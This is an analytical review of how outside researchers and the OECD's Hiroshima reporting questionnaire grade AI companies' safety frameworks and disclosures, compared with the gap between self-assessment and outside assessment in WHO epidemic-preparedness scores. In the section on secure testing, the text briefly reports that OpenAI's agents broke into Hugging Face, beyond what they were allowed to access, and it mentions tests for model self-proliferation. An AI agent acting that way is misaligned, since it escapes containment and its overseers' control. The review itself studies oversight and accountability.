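A safety framework is easier to grade than a promise about internal work, because the document itself is what researchers want to judge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the 12 frameworks published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is in charge. The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving less credit when a company wrote that it "may consider" a measure than when it wrote that it will take it.

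Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Under one criterion, a company should state the most risk it is willing to accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. All 12 companies scored below 25% on setting such limits. None had a proper process for discovering kinds of risk that it hadn't already listed.

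The low marks partly reflect the standard, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational, acknowledging that a young field will naturally fall short of industries with decades of practice. Their comparison between companies avoids this problem. A framework that combined the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, so the typical company could triple its mark by adopting its rivals' best provisions.

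SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the study, also rated companies in 2024, but those ratings covered all their public documents instead of only their frameworks, so the scores don't show a clear trend over time. Stelling and colleagues did find revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. Anthropic's leading score is also out of date because it is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

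The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. Its 37 indicators include companies' policies, testing, treatment of whistleblowers and record of harmful incidents. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 2026. Seven outside experts then gave grades from A to F in the areas they knew best. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, so readers cannot recalculate a grade from the evidence as they can with Canada's scored questionnaire.

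Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Since the previous edition, in the winter of 2025, Meta had improved from a D, while OpenAI had slipped from a C+ and xAI from a D. The institute kept 35 indicators from that edition, so these comparisons are more reliable than those in the transparency index. But it added two indicators, on harmful incidents and military use, and a new expert joined the panel. Small changes in grade may therefore have little to do with changes at the companies. The first edition, in 2024, covered six companies. Anthropic got the top grade, a C, and Meta failed, according to a magazine article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

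The same companies look very different depending on who is marking them:

| | White House commitments (to end of 2024) | Transparency index (2025) | Safety frameworks (2025) | AI Safety Index (summer 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 80% | 46 | 34% | C+ |
| **OpenAI** | 83% | 35 | 33% | C |
| **Google / Google DeepMind** | 77% | 41 | 20% | C |
| **Meta** | 67% | 31 | 21% | D+ |
| **IBM** | 53% | 95 | Not graded | Not graded |
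| **xAI** | Not a signatory | 14 | 16% | F |

Readers will learn very little from a company's score unless they know what the researchers counted. OpenAI came first of 16 companies on the White House commitments but met only a third of the standard for safety frameworks. IBM's score was almost perfect on transparency but mediocre on its promises.

The four projects' scores are also not fully independent of one another. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its section on safety frameworks, although the institute's experts do the grading. If SaferAI misread a framework, the mistake could affect both results.

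### Disclosure and conduct

A company that protects its model weights well but publishes nothing about it gets zero for weight security, the same score as a company that doesn't protect them at all. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that the White House commitments required publication only on public reporting, so a company may have kept all the others without leaving public evidence. They still think it fair to judge companies by what they disclose, because the promises were public and prominent and the companies have said that they support transparency. They also argue that most companies could disclose more without harming their security or their business. At least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, which suggests that disclosing such information isn't reckless.

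This is a good reason to hold silence against a company, but it does not show what the company did. The study's title is a question about whether companies "make good" on their commitments, and readers can easily take a low score to mean a broken promise. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) did something similar. Citing a study whose results match those of Wang and colleagues, it described companies as having "inconsistently fulfilled" their commitments and as showing the least commitment to securing model weights. The evidence supports only the claim that they had published the least about securing them.

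For the 2025 transparency index, Wan and colleagues asked companies how they prevented the theft of their models, and eight of 13 disclosed enough to get the point. The researchers explain that the index itself led some companies to publish new information. The two samples and sets of questions differ, but it seems unlikely that several companies built their defences within a few months because of a questionnaire. They probably already had some protection and hadn't described it. If so, the earlier zeros were largely due to companies not disclosing what they did.

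The opposite mistake, giving a company credit for good documents when its conduct is bad, may be more dangerous. xAI scored 31% for analysing how its models could cause harm, the second-best result among the 12 frameworks, because it had published concrete scenarios. But Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, even though it had committed in its framework to sharing its test results. The draft framework had also set specific danger thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber abilities. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version in August.

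A framework can also score well even if its contents are badly chosen. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a company had set a threshold, but they couldn't tell whether it was low enough to catch a dangerous model in time. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for helpful steps even when the companies' other actions undermined those steps. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

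The Future of Life Institute comes closest to measuring conduct. It includes results from outside safety tests of the companies' models and uses investigative journalism to find practices the companies haven't disclosed. For much of the rest, it says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. The experts who graded xAI's model on safety tests therefore had better evidence than those who graded any company's internal safeguards.

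Documents are strong evidence when a developer changes the promise itself. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause development unilaterally. Anyone can establish this by comparing the old text with the new one, without access to a laboratory.

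### Writing for the rubric

Once researchers publish their criteria, companies can write to satisfy them. For the 2025 transparency index, Wan and colleagues gave companies an example of a good answer to each question for the first time. Almost every answer from IBM copied the format of the example, and IBM got 95 points. SaferAI also helped write the safety framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and then graded it. G42 scored 24% and came third, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues disclose this connection, and a score of 24% is little sign of favouritism, but the result suggests that knowing what graders want is an advantage.

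Whether this is harmful depends on the question. IBM disclosed that its model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million for the final training run. Only one other company, Writer, disclosed its model's cost. Even if IBM published these figures only to get a point, the public still has them. By contrast, a company that adds "nature, limitations and impact" to the description of a literacy fund can raise its score without improving anything else.

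Yes-or-no scoring also gives companies little reason to exceed the minimum. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported that it had trained a model on 768 chips of one type and 2,048 of another. A year later it reported "about 1,500 processors" for a newer model, with a rough split between the two manufacturers. The second answer was vaguer but received the same score. Wan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in companies' overall scores. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum that they scored all ranked in the middle. They think this is because large companies want to avoid an embarrassing result but gain little from an outstanding one.

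A company can also decline to take part, though this may lower its score. In the 2026 AI Safety Index, the five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places. Answering is itself one of the 37 indicators, and the answers give the experts more to credit, but responsible companies may also be more willing to respond. Answering alone evidently can't raise a company's score very much, since Z.ai answered and finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't, on a scale where an A is worth four points.

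Researchers can make their questions harder each year, as Wan and colleagues did, but then they can't compare one year with the next. They can also ask for things a company can't supply by writing well. The 2025 transparency index gives a point for a reproducible risk evaluation only if the company publishes the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat it. Of the 13 companies, only IBM did so.

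## The G7 reporting questionnaire for AI developers

When a company publishes nothing about how it guards its models, researchers who work from public documents have to guess why. A questionnaire could remove some of the guesswork by asking the company directly. The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large democracies, has tried this with the Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire on AI risk management that the OECD runs for it. This is the closest thing so far to a trial of self-assessment for AI developers, because companies answered the same questions in public and three teams then studied the results. But it had no control group, and companies chose whether to take part.

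### Thirty-nine open questions

The questionnaire is based on a code of conduct that the G7 adopted in December 2023, after starting work on it at a summit in Hiroshima that May. The code lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as reducing risks before release and sharing information about incidents. The G7 then asked the OECD for a way to monitor whether companies that accepted the code were following it. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from ten countries tested a draft in the summer of 2024. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the 17 organisations that helped develop the framework, so some developers had a say in the questions they would later answer.

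Version 1, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, opened in February 2025. It had 39 questions in seven sections:

1. identifying and evaluating risks
2. managing risks and securing information
3. publishing information about AI systems
4. internal governance and incidents
5. labelling AI-generated content
6. research on safety and harms to society
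7. benefits to people and the world

Companies answered almost all the questions in their own words. Several items combined multiple questions. One covered whether a company measures risk and with what caveats, whether a range of outsiders can report incidents to it, and whether it rewards people who disclose flaws. Another had five parts on security, from protecting model weights to detecting insider threats. A company could answer only one part of such an item without leaving the box empty.

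The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* (HAIP is the Hiroshima AI Process) estimated that the form would take three to four hours. At the end, the company ticked a box to confirm that its answers were accurate and truthful to the best of its knowledge. The company was supposed to complete the form again at least every 12 months.

The OECD published each report in full after its staff checked that the organisation was based in an eligible country, had answered every question and had supplied working links. They did not check whether the answers were true. Under the rules, the OECD may remove an organisation from its list of participants for giving inaccurate information or for acting inconsistently with its report. Removal could embarrass a large company, but the OECD would probably have to rely on a journalist, an employee or a court to discover the problem.

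### What the companies sent in

By the end of November 2025, 24 organisations had reported, and a 25th followed in December. Nine were Japanese and seven American. They included Microsoft, OpenAI, three firms with fewer than ten employees, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. Neither Meta nor xAI sent a report.

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* examines the first 20 reports, and *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the findings. The OECD found, for example, that developers of highly capable models had set thresholds for extra safeguards, and that companies selling to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Larger firms were trying out watermarks and similar ways to trace AI-generated content, but few organisations had adopted them. The finding of low adoption is fairly credible because companies had little reason to understate their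 progress.

Some of the OECD's other conclusions go further than the reports can support. The summary states that investment in AI safety is growing, although the OECD had only one round of reports and the companies gave few figures. In a press release, the OECD (2025) announced that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, but it had established only that the developers reported taking such steps. Readers could easily mistake the companies' own accounts for findings that the OECD had checked.

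Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) were more critical in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. They worked at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaigns on digital rights. They read 24 reports, surveyed 110 people in the AI field and interviewed developers, companies that use AI, civil-society groups and people who had designed the framework.

The reports ran from nine to 60 pages. Microsoft's was 60 pages long, OpenAI's 30, Google's 28 and Anthropic's ten, according to an appendix by Bogen and colleagues. About a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other websites. Some links provided more detail, but others were given instead of an answer. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information on particular models, and one focused more on its models. A customer comparing two reports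 might therefore be comparing one company's general policy with information about another's product.

The answers lacked detail partly because of how the questions were worded. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company could answer without explaining how it did X. Companies tended to reply that they had privacy policies but said little about specific measures, such as obscuring personal details in training data. Most organisations also did not distinguish their current practices from those they were planning or piloting. They described red-teaming and safety tests but rarely included figures, such as error rates, that would show how well these worked.

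Bogen and colleagues also noticed that developers under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than others and pointed to documents they had already published, even though they had the staff to write detailed answers. The study doesn't name these developers, although it names two smaller participants when discussing their reports. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are donors to Brookings, and one of the study's authors had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study came out. The study discloses both facts, and its criticisms are fairly harsh, but it would have been more useful if it had said which companies they applied to.

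### Three answers to the same question

One question in the first section was about how a company tests whether a model is fit to move "beyond the development stage". Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers it with one sentence directing readers to a section of the company's online Transparency Hub. Of Anthropic's 39 answers, 36 refer readers to other pages in this way. The hub may well contain more than Anthropic's rivals wrote, but Anthropic can edit it at any time, so a reader who follows the link a year later can't be sure of seeing what the company vouched for in April 2025.

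In its report of the same title, OpenAI answers with several paragraphs and some numbers. Before launching GPT-4o, the company gave more than 100 outside red-teamers access to versions of the model over several months. They came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages. OpenAI also names outside organisations that tested its models, including METR and the British and American AI safety institutes, any of which could object if the description were wrong. However, the numbers measure how much testing took place, not what it found. GPT-4o was also already 11 months old when the report came out.

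Google's report covers methods in the most detail. It describes two internal red teams, public hacking events and AI agents trained to look for weaknesses in other AI systems. It also lists dangers that Google tests its models for, including cyberattacks, persuasion and "self-proliferation", in which a model spreads copies of itself. The answer doesn't include the number of people or tests involved, or how often a model failed.

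None of the three companies explained in this answer what test result would keep a model in development, which is what a reader would most need to know. OpenAI and Google mentioned the danger thresholds in their safety frameworks, but in reply to another question. All three answered "yes" when asked whether they used incident reports to identify risks. The form allowed only yes or no for this question, but Google added an explanation in an optional comments box.

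Asked about secure testing, OpenAI answered that "testing occurs in environments which meet high security standards" and mentioned access restricted to authorised users, logging and monitoring. Fifteen months later, its agents broke into Hugging Face. The answer may have been accurate when OpenAI wrote it, but most of the measures it described control people's access to the test environment, and it gave no details on what would keep a model inside. OpenAI had not updated its report by the time of the break-in, despite the rule on yearly updates. Its next report appeared in October 2026.

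### The benefits that participants describe

The strongest argument for the questionnaire is that companies learn something by filling it in. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 participants, seven Japanese companies and four American ones. They spent about 30 to 45 minutes with each company, and most of the interviewees had drafted their company's answers. Many said that the work had made departments coordinate and had helped staff reach a shared understanding of who was responsible for what. Participants told the OECD much the same, and some were surprised that the exercise had improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams.

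Some interviewees mostly rearranged information already public, while others had to collect data and prepare new documents. Several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the exercise to the departments whose help they needed. The companies also wrote for different readers, including international bodies, regulators, business customers, the public and their own staff. A company writing to win customers has a reason to leave out an embarrassing test result, even if that result was useful in internal discussions.

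The people who drafted the reports are in a good position to know whether lawyers and engineers talked to each other, so their accounts are reasonable evidence that the questionnaire can have this effect, but they can't show how common it is. All 11 companies interviewed were large. Neither Anthropic nor the five small and medium-sized organisations among the first 19 took part. Companies that considered reporting and decided against it weren't in the sample, and they may have expected less benefit. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped develop the framework filed a report in the first round.

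The interviewees also had some reason to be positive, since they had just put a lot of effort into the reports. Ema and colleagues promised them anonymity, but some interviews included several companies at once, which may have made people less frank about their employers. The complaints deserve somewhat more weight than the praise. Many interviewees said they couldn't tell what some questions were for or how much detail to give, though this could also be a convenient excuse for thin answers.

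Bogen and colleagues surveyed a wider group, including people whose organisations had not filed a report. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the results don't represent the whole AI field. Researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation, and about half of all respondents had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail. Bogen and colleagues also asked participants whether completing the report had helped prompt changes in their organisation's policies, with the options "Yes", "Maybe" and "No", but they don't report how many chose each one. Even a few answers, with examples of the changes, would have been better evidence of learning than general statements about coordination.

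Participants were much less keen on being compared. At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, Ema and colleagues presented possible criteria for evaluating the reports and a sample ranking, and some participants objected strongly. The researchers came to share the concern, warning that simple scores would lead companies to pursue high scores rather than real openness. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. The OECD reports a similar objection, that rankings could penalise honesty. A company that admits to a failed test could indeed rank below one that doesn't disclose its failure.

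If nobody compares the reports, a company gains little by having better practices than its rivals. Bogen and colleagues think this could discourage careful companies from taking part, but also that companies may resist comparison because it would expose their gaps. Some people at the Tokyo meeting and in the interviews wanted companies to get credit just for submitting a report. This would probably attract more participants, but it would reward a company that filled nine pages with links as much as one that described its failures.

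### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The OECD said it wanted to make it easier for more kinds of organisation to take part, especially small and medium-sized businesses. According to a participants' guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2026), the seven sections are unchanged, but many questions now combine tick boxes with written answers. Respondents also state whether they develop models, build applications or put AI systems into use, and the form lists recommended questions for each role.

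The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* goes into more detail on several subjects that version 1 left open:

| Subject | Version 1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Severe risks** | How the company defines or classifies risks | A list to tick, and a written answer on how it sets thresholds for unacceptable risk |
| **Decision to release** | How it tests whether a model is ready to leave development | Who decides, what evidence and approvals they need, and which safeguards must be in place |
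| **Outside testing** | Whether and how it uses independent experts | A box for independent red-teaming, and a question on whether national AI safety institutes take part |
| **Secure testing** | When testing takes place in secure environments, "if at all", and how | A list of 15 measures, including limits on a system's internet access |
| **AI agents** | No separate question | Boxes for risks from agents and from several agents interacting |

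The question on releasing a model is the biggest improvement. To answer it properly, a company has to name the person or committee in charge and explain what would satisfy them. None of the three developers did this in their answers on testing in 2025. The question is still open-ended, however, so a company could reply that "senior leaders review all relevant evidence" and reveal very little.

The tick boxes make some comparisons easier. Readers can now count how many developers report using independent red-teamers without reading every report and interpreting the prose. But a company that hires one outsider for a day ticks the same box as a company that gives a team access for three months. The OECD's questionnaire for governments has the same weakness, but it has a separate box for plans, which the developers' lists of risk and security practices lack.

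The form also lets respondents skip the 15 boxes on secure testing and describe their approach "more generally" under "other". A company that doesn't limit its agents' internet access could use this option to avoid drawing attention to that empty box. The option may be justified, since a detailed list of defences could help an attacker, but it makes companies harder to compare on a subject where their differences matter a great deal.

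Some of the questionnaire's checkboxes present ordinary development work as a safeguard. In a list of ways to promote lawful use of training data, a company can tick a box for cleaning or "tokenization" of data as part of "a transformative data preparation process", though practically every developer of language models splits its training text into tokens. Another box is for training that makes "non-consumptive use" of data. Both phrases resemble arguments that AI companies make when defending themselves against copyright claims. The same list has a box for avoiding websites known for large-scale piracy, but a developer could tick the other two without excluding any pirated books.

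Version 2.0 does little about the shortage of numbers. Many questions have a "Tools used / Metrics used" field, but companies only have to name the metric, not give the result. A developer can therefore report that it measures how often its model refuses dangerous requests without giving the refusal rate.

The revision made the reports somewhat easier to compare and much easier to write, but no easier to trust. The OECD still does not check the answers, and the disclaimer on its list of reports states that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publication. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues had recommended that companies show which parts of a report were independently audited, who audited them, when, and what they found. The new form's section on identifying risks covers outside tests of a company's models, but not outside checks of the report itself.

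### The reports from the second round

The OECD published 31 reports on 2 October 2026 and four more in November. Sixteen of the 35 came from organisations that had reported in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and 19 came from newcomers. The newcomers include the Canadian model developer Cohere and ten organisations based in France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026 and had no participants in the first round. One of the ten is RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport. The new version of the questionnaire probably helped raise participation, although the French government's promotion of it may have mattered as much as its simpler form.

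Many organisations have been slower to report than they promised. In May, the OECD (2026) named some 55 organisations that had pledged to use the new version, but only about 20 of them had a new report on its website by the end of November. The French model developer Mistral was among those without one. Nine first-round participants had not filed again, and their reports were all more than a year old. They included Amazon and SoftBank, which had both made the pledge. The annual reporting rule evidently puts little pressure on companies that ignore it.

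The OECD invited organisations that wanted to be in its next review to report by 1 September 2026. It had not published that review by the end of November, so there is no systematic evidence yet on whether the answers have improved. The best way to check would be to compare the old and new answers of the 16 organisations that reported in both rounds, counting the figures, the links and the plans that had since become practice. If Anthropic now explains in the report itself who decides to release a model and on what evidence, the new questions will have produced information that the old ones didn't.

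## Self-ratings compared with outside checks

When a company answers the Hiroshima questionnaire a second time and at greater length, readers learn more about what it is willing to disclose, but not whether either answer is true. The best test of honesty is to compare a respondent's score for itself with an outsider's score for the same respondent, on the same questions and at about the same time. Comparing different respondents works less well, because ministries that score themselves may get better results than ministries scored by outsiders either by overrating themselves or by being better run. When both scores describe one ministry, its real quality affects both, so it largely cancels out of the difference.

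The inflation gap is the self-given score minus the score that an outside assessor gives on the same scale. A country that gives itself 73 out of 100 and gets 60 from the assessor has a gap of 13 points. AI questionnaires rarely produce both scores. Even UNESCO's readiness methodology leads to a single joint report. Most of the evidence on the gap therefore comes from public health, defence contracting and banking.

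### Even and uneven inflation

An average gap between self-ratings and outside scores can be harmless or seriously misleading, depending on how evenly respondents inflate their ratings. The table shows two cases with invented scores for four countries. In the first, every country rates itself 13 points above its outside score. In the second, the average gap is also 13 points, but country D adds 35 points and country A adds only two.

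| Country | Outside score | Self-score, even inflation | Self-score, uneven inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 70 (1st) | 83 (1st) | 72 (2nd) |
| **B** | 60 (2nd) | 73 (2nd) | 65 (3rd) |
| **C** | 50 (3rd) | 63 (3rd) | 60 (4th) |
| **D** | 40 (4th) | 53 (4th) | 75 (1st) |

When inflation is even, the ranking stays the same, and a donor that wants to help the weakest country still picks D. When inflation is uneven, D has the highest self-score and the donor picks C. The correlation between the self-scores and the outside scores is exactly 1 with even inflation and about −0.08 with uneven inflation. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship.

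Uniform inflation still causes errors when someone applies a fixed cut-off. A donor that helps every country scoring below 50 would help D if it used the outside scores, but no country if it used either set of self-scores. Anyone judging whether self-scores are usable therefore needs both the average gap and the correlation.

### Two scores for epidemic preparedness

The International Health Regulations require 196 states to maintain the capacity to detect and contain the spread of disease across borders. Each state scores itself on these capacities every year and reports the scores to the World Health Organization (WHO). In Sierra Leone, according to *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan*, officials responsible for human health, animal health, the environment and national security hold a workshop lasting two or three days, with support from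 the WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Small groups discuss what evidence they have for each score, then present their recommendations to the whole workshop for consensus.

The Ebola outbreak in West Africa gave the WHO reason to doubt countries' self-scores. In 2015 its regional offices sent missions to check whether other countries could handle an imported case. *Joint External Evaluation* (Bell, Tappero and colleagues, 2017) reports the results for the Eastern Mediterranean region. Of the countries assessed there, 84% had reported contingency plans for airports, ports and border crossings, but the missions found such plans in only 30%. All of them had reported a committee to coordinate ministries, but the missions found one in only 25% of the countries. The missions used an Ebola checklist with a different purpose from the yearly questionnaire, so some countries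 may have had a general plan that didn't satisfy it, but this difference is less likely to explain the missing committees.

In February 2016 the WHO and its partners approved the Joint External Evaluation, which a state can request and should ideally repeat every four or five years. The state first scores itself using the evaluation's tool. A team of roughly eight to 12 foreign experts then spends about a week in the country, where it reviews the scores with national experts in 19 subject areas and visits sites. *Joint external evaluation of the international health regulations (2005) capacity* sets out the scale for South Sudan, which runs from 1 ("no capacity") through 2 ("limited"), 3 ("developed") and 4 ("demonstrated") to 5 ("sustainable capacity").

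Bell and colleagues describe the visitors and their hosts as developing the resulting scores jointly. A tactful team may therefore leave some inflated ratings uncorrected, which would make the measured gap too small. The team may also give too little credit to a working system if officials prepare badly and can't produce the documents.

### The size of the gap

In the earliest same-year comparison, *Measuring Global Health Security*, Tsai and Katz found that outside scores for 32 countries were consistently 1 to 1.5 points lower than the countries' self-ratings on the five-point scale. A capacity rated "demonstrated" is one point above one rated "developed".

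In the largest study, *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (June 2026), Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues compared 108 external evaluations of 93 states with the states' self-scores from the same years. They matched questions that measured the same thing, producing 1,445 pairs of scores, and converted the scores to a 100-point scale on which one level is worth 20 points. The self-scores were on average 13 points higher than the external scores. The gap was 20 points in 2016–2017, eight in 2018–2020 and six from mid-2022 to the end of 2023. In that last period, the difference was not statistically significant for 25 of the 28 matched questions.

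This looks like a success for the WHO, which rewrote both tools several times over those years, but there are reasons to read the trend cautiously. The researchers all work for the WHO, as they disclose. Until 2018 the yearly questionnaire didn't use the five levels, so part of the original 20 points may come from converting one kind of score into another. Evaluations are voluntary, and the 22 in the latest period came mostly from different countries than the 52 in the earliest. With only 22 pairs per question, a real gap of several points can fail to reach statistical significance.

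An average gap near zero can also hide large errors that cancel out. In *An ecological study on the association between International Health Regulations (IHR)*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) found a correlation of 0.92 between overall self-scores and outside scores for 96 countries, so the self-scores put countries in nearly the same order as the outside scores. For single subjects the correlation was lower, ranging from 0.79 for radiation emergencies to 0.51 for staffing. Yet staffing was the only subject on which another study, by Tsai and Turbat, found no significant average gap in either of the two years it covered. Together, these results suggest that some countries overrate their staffing while others underrate it.

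Even a correlation of 0.92 does not show that self-scores rank similar countries correctly, which is the comparison a donor is more likely to need. Lee and colleagues' sample ranged from very poor to very rich countries, and both kinds of score rose closely with a measure of basic health coverage. Self-scores could therefore correlate highly with outside scores by separating rich countries from poor ones, even if they misorder similar ones. However, the outside scores dated from 2016 to 2019 and the self-scores all from 2019, so real changes in between may have lowered the correlation.

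### Which countries inflate most

In *Is countries' transparency associated with gaps between countries' self and external evaluations*, Tsai and Turbat (2020) tested whether governments that face a free press and an active opposition score themselves more honestly. They studied 74 countries that had published an external evaluation. As a proxy for transparency, they used civil liberties ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation that grades countries on political freedom. They divided the countries into those with an above-average gap between self and external scores and those with a smaller one.

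A simple comparison using the 2016 self-scores went against Tsai and Turbat's hypothesis. Countries with strong civil liberties made up 30% of the group with large gaps but only 6% of the group with smaller gaps. Because free countries also tend to be rich, Tsai and Turbat ran a regression that included the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. A higher development category roughly tripled the odds of a large gap. Civil liberties had no statistically significant effect, but the uncertainty range included substantial effects in either direction.

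Tsai and Turbat think that rich countries have more experts of their own, who disagree with the visitors about what the standards mean. They also saw signs that large gaps were more common among both the freest and the least free countries. Some unfree countries with few doctors and nurses had given themselves 100 on more than 80% of the items for years. A regression that tests for a steady rise or fall can miss a U-shaped pattern, so the study doesn't show that transparency is irrelevant.

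The smaller gap in less developed countries may also be partly due to how Tsai and Turbat converted the scores. They divided the self-scores, which were percentages, by 20 to match the outside scores, but the outside scale starts at 1. A country with no capacity at all would therefore get 0 from itself and 1 from the outside evaluators, and so would appear to underrate itself.

With more years of data, the link to wealth mostly disappears. Bishowkarma and colleagues found average gaps of 11 points in high-income countries, 12 in low-income countries, 15 in upper-middle-income countries and 17 in lower-middle-income countries, with wide and overlapping margins of error. The differences between regions were larger, from 8 points in Europe to 23 in South-East Asia. But 70% of the South-East Asian evaluations used the earliest tools, compared with a third of the European ones, and gaps were largest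 everywhere when those tools were in use. No type of country is yet known to reliably inflate its scores more than others, so readers can't correct self-scores by subtracting a standard amount.

### Reasons for a gap other than lying

A state can honestly rate itself higher than outside assessors do. The simplest reason is that conditions can change between the self-assessment and the visit. For example, a laboratory may lose its funding. Bishowkarma and colleagues limited this problem by using only scores from the same calendar year, and they still found a gap. There is also no obvious reason for such changes to affect scores in only one direction, since laboratories open as well as close.

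Different readings of the scale tend to make self-ratings higher than external ones. In *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities*, Razavi, Collins and colleagues (2021) matched 23 of the 24 items in the yearly self-assessment to items in the external evaluation. For ten of the 23, the external evaluation required more detail. For example, the self-assessment has one item on communicating with the public in an emergency, while the external evaluation has five, including one on dealing with rumours and misinformation. A country with a good press office but no plan for rumours could honestly give itself a high score and receive a lower one from external evaluators.

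Bishowkarma and colleagues suggest a similar difference over evidence, in which officials may think it enough that a capacity exists, while the visitors want to see it function. The two groups disagreed most about countries in the middle of the scale, where most have some version of a system and the argument is over how well it works. The ends of the scale also leave less room to disagree. The OECD's question on redress for harm from AI leaves room for the same disagreement about whether a system must work or only exist.

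A self-score may also be wrong because of a simple misunderstanding. Bishowkarma and colleagues note that the score depends on how well the responsible official knows the tool and how many other ministries and regions take part. An official who doesn't consult the provinces may sincerely believe that a national programme reaches them. Training and clearer definitions can fix this, as well as differences in how people read the scale.

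The gap shrank to six points after the WHO improved its tools, but this does not show how much of the original gap came from confusion and how much from dishonesty. Clearer questions make false answers easier to expose, so they may also have discouraged some lying. Tsai and Turbat found that self-scores fell in every subject between 2016 and 2017, while the WHO was still using the old questionnaire. They suggest that countries had learned the visitors' standards, feared being caught out, or had lost funding and become less prepared.

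A cleaner test would compare the final scores with those each country gives itself, using the external evaluation's own tool, shortly before the evaluators arrive. Both sets use the same questions and scale and are only weeks apart, so differences in timing and wording would largely disappear. But officials would know that experts were about to check their answers, so the test would only show how honest states are when they expect an inspection.

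### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

Calculating the inflation gap assumes that the outside score is correct, and researchers used the pandemic to test that assumption. Many of them used the Global Health Security Index, in which outside researchers grade countries from 0 to 100. The United States ranked first just before the pandemic, with 83.5 points, but then had one of the highest death tolls in the world. An early analysis, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found no relationship between either rating and how fast countries detected the virus or how many people died.

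*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) reports a much more thorough test, covering 177 countries and territories. The researchers adjusted infection rates and the share of infected people who died for factors such as age, income and population density, then compared them with 12 measures of preparedness, including scores from the external evaluations. None of the 12 had a meaningful association with either outcome, but higher trust in government and in other people was associated with fewer infections.

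Defenders of the scores point out that a well-prepared country finds and counts more of its cases, which makes it look worse. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) corrected for this and for age and income in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*. After these corrections, a 10% higher score on the index was associated with a death rate about 16% lower in the first 100 days of a country's outbreak and about 10% lower over 300 days, though the latter was only borderline significant. One member of the team worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index. Undercounting can't fully explain the disagreement with Bollyky and colleagues, because both teams used estimates from the same institute, which had already tried to correct for it.

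The result of a comparison can also depend on when it is made. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at Britain and the major European Union countries. Early in the pandemic, the countries with higher scores had higher death rates. By the end of 2020 there was no relationship, and by July 2021 the higher-scoring countries had lower death rates. The virus may have reached some well-prepared countries first.

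The most recent study suggests that the scores partly measure wealth. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared deaths in 59 countries with the number expected from earlier years. Countries with higher scores had fewer extra deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link was weaker among advanced economies alone and among emerging economies alone. The study used the 2021 edition of the index, which its compilers finished during the pandemic, so the scores weren't a pure forecast.

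A state that closes its inflation gap therefore agrees with its assessors, but both may still be giving credit for plans and committees that make little difference in a crisis. Outside assessors of AI governance could easily make the same mistake, since they also tend to look for strategies, institutions and written procedures, and have had far less chance to learn which of these prevent harm.

### US agencies' inventories of their own AI

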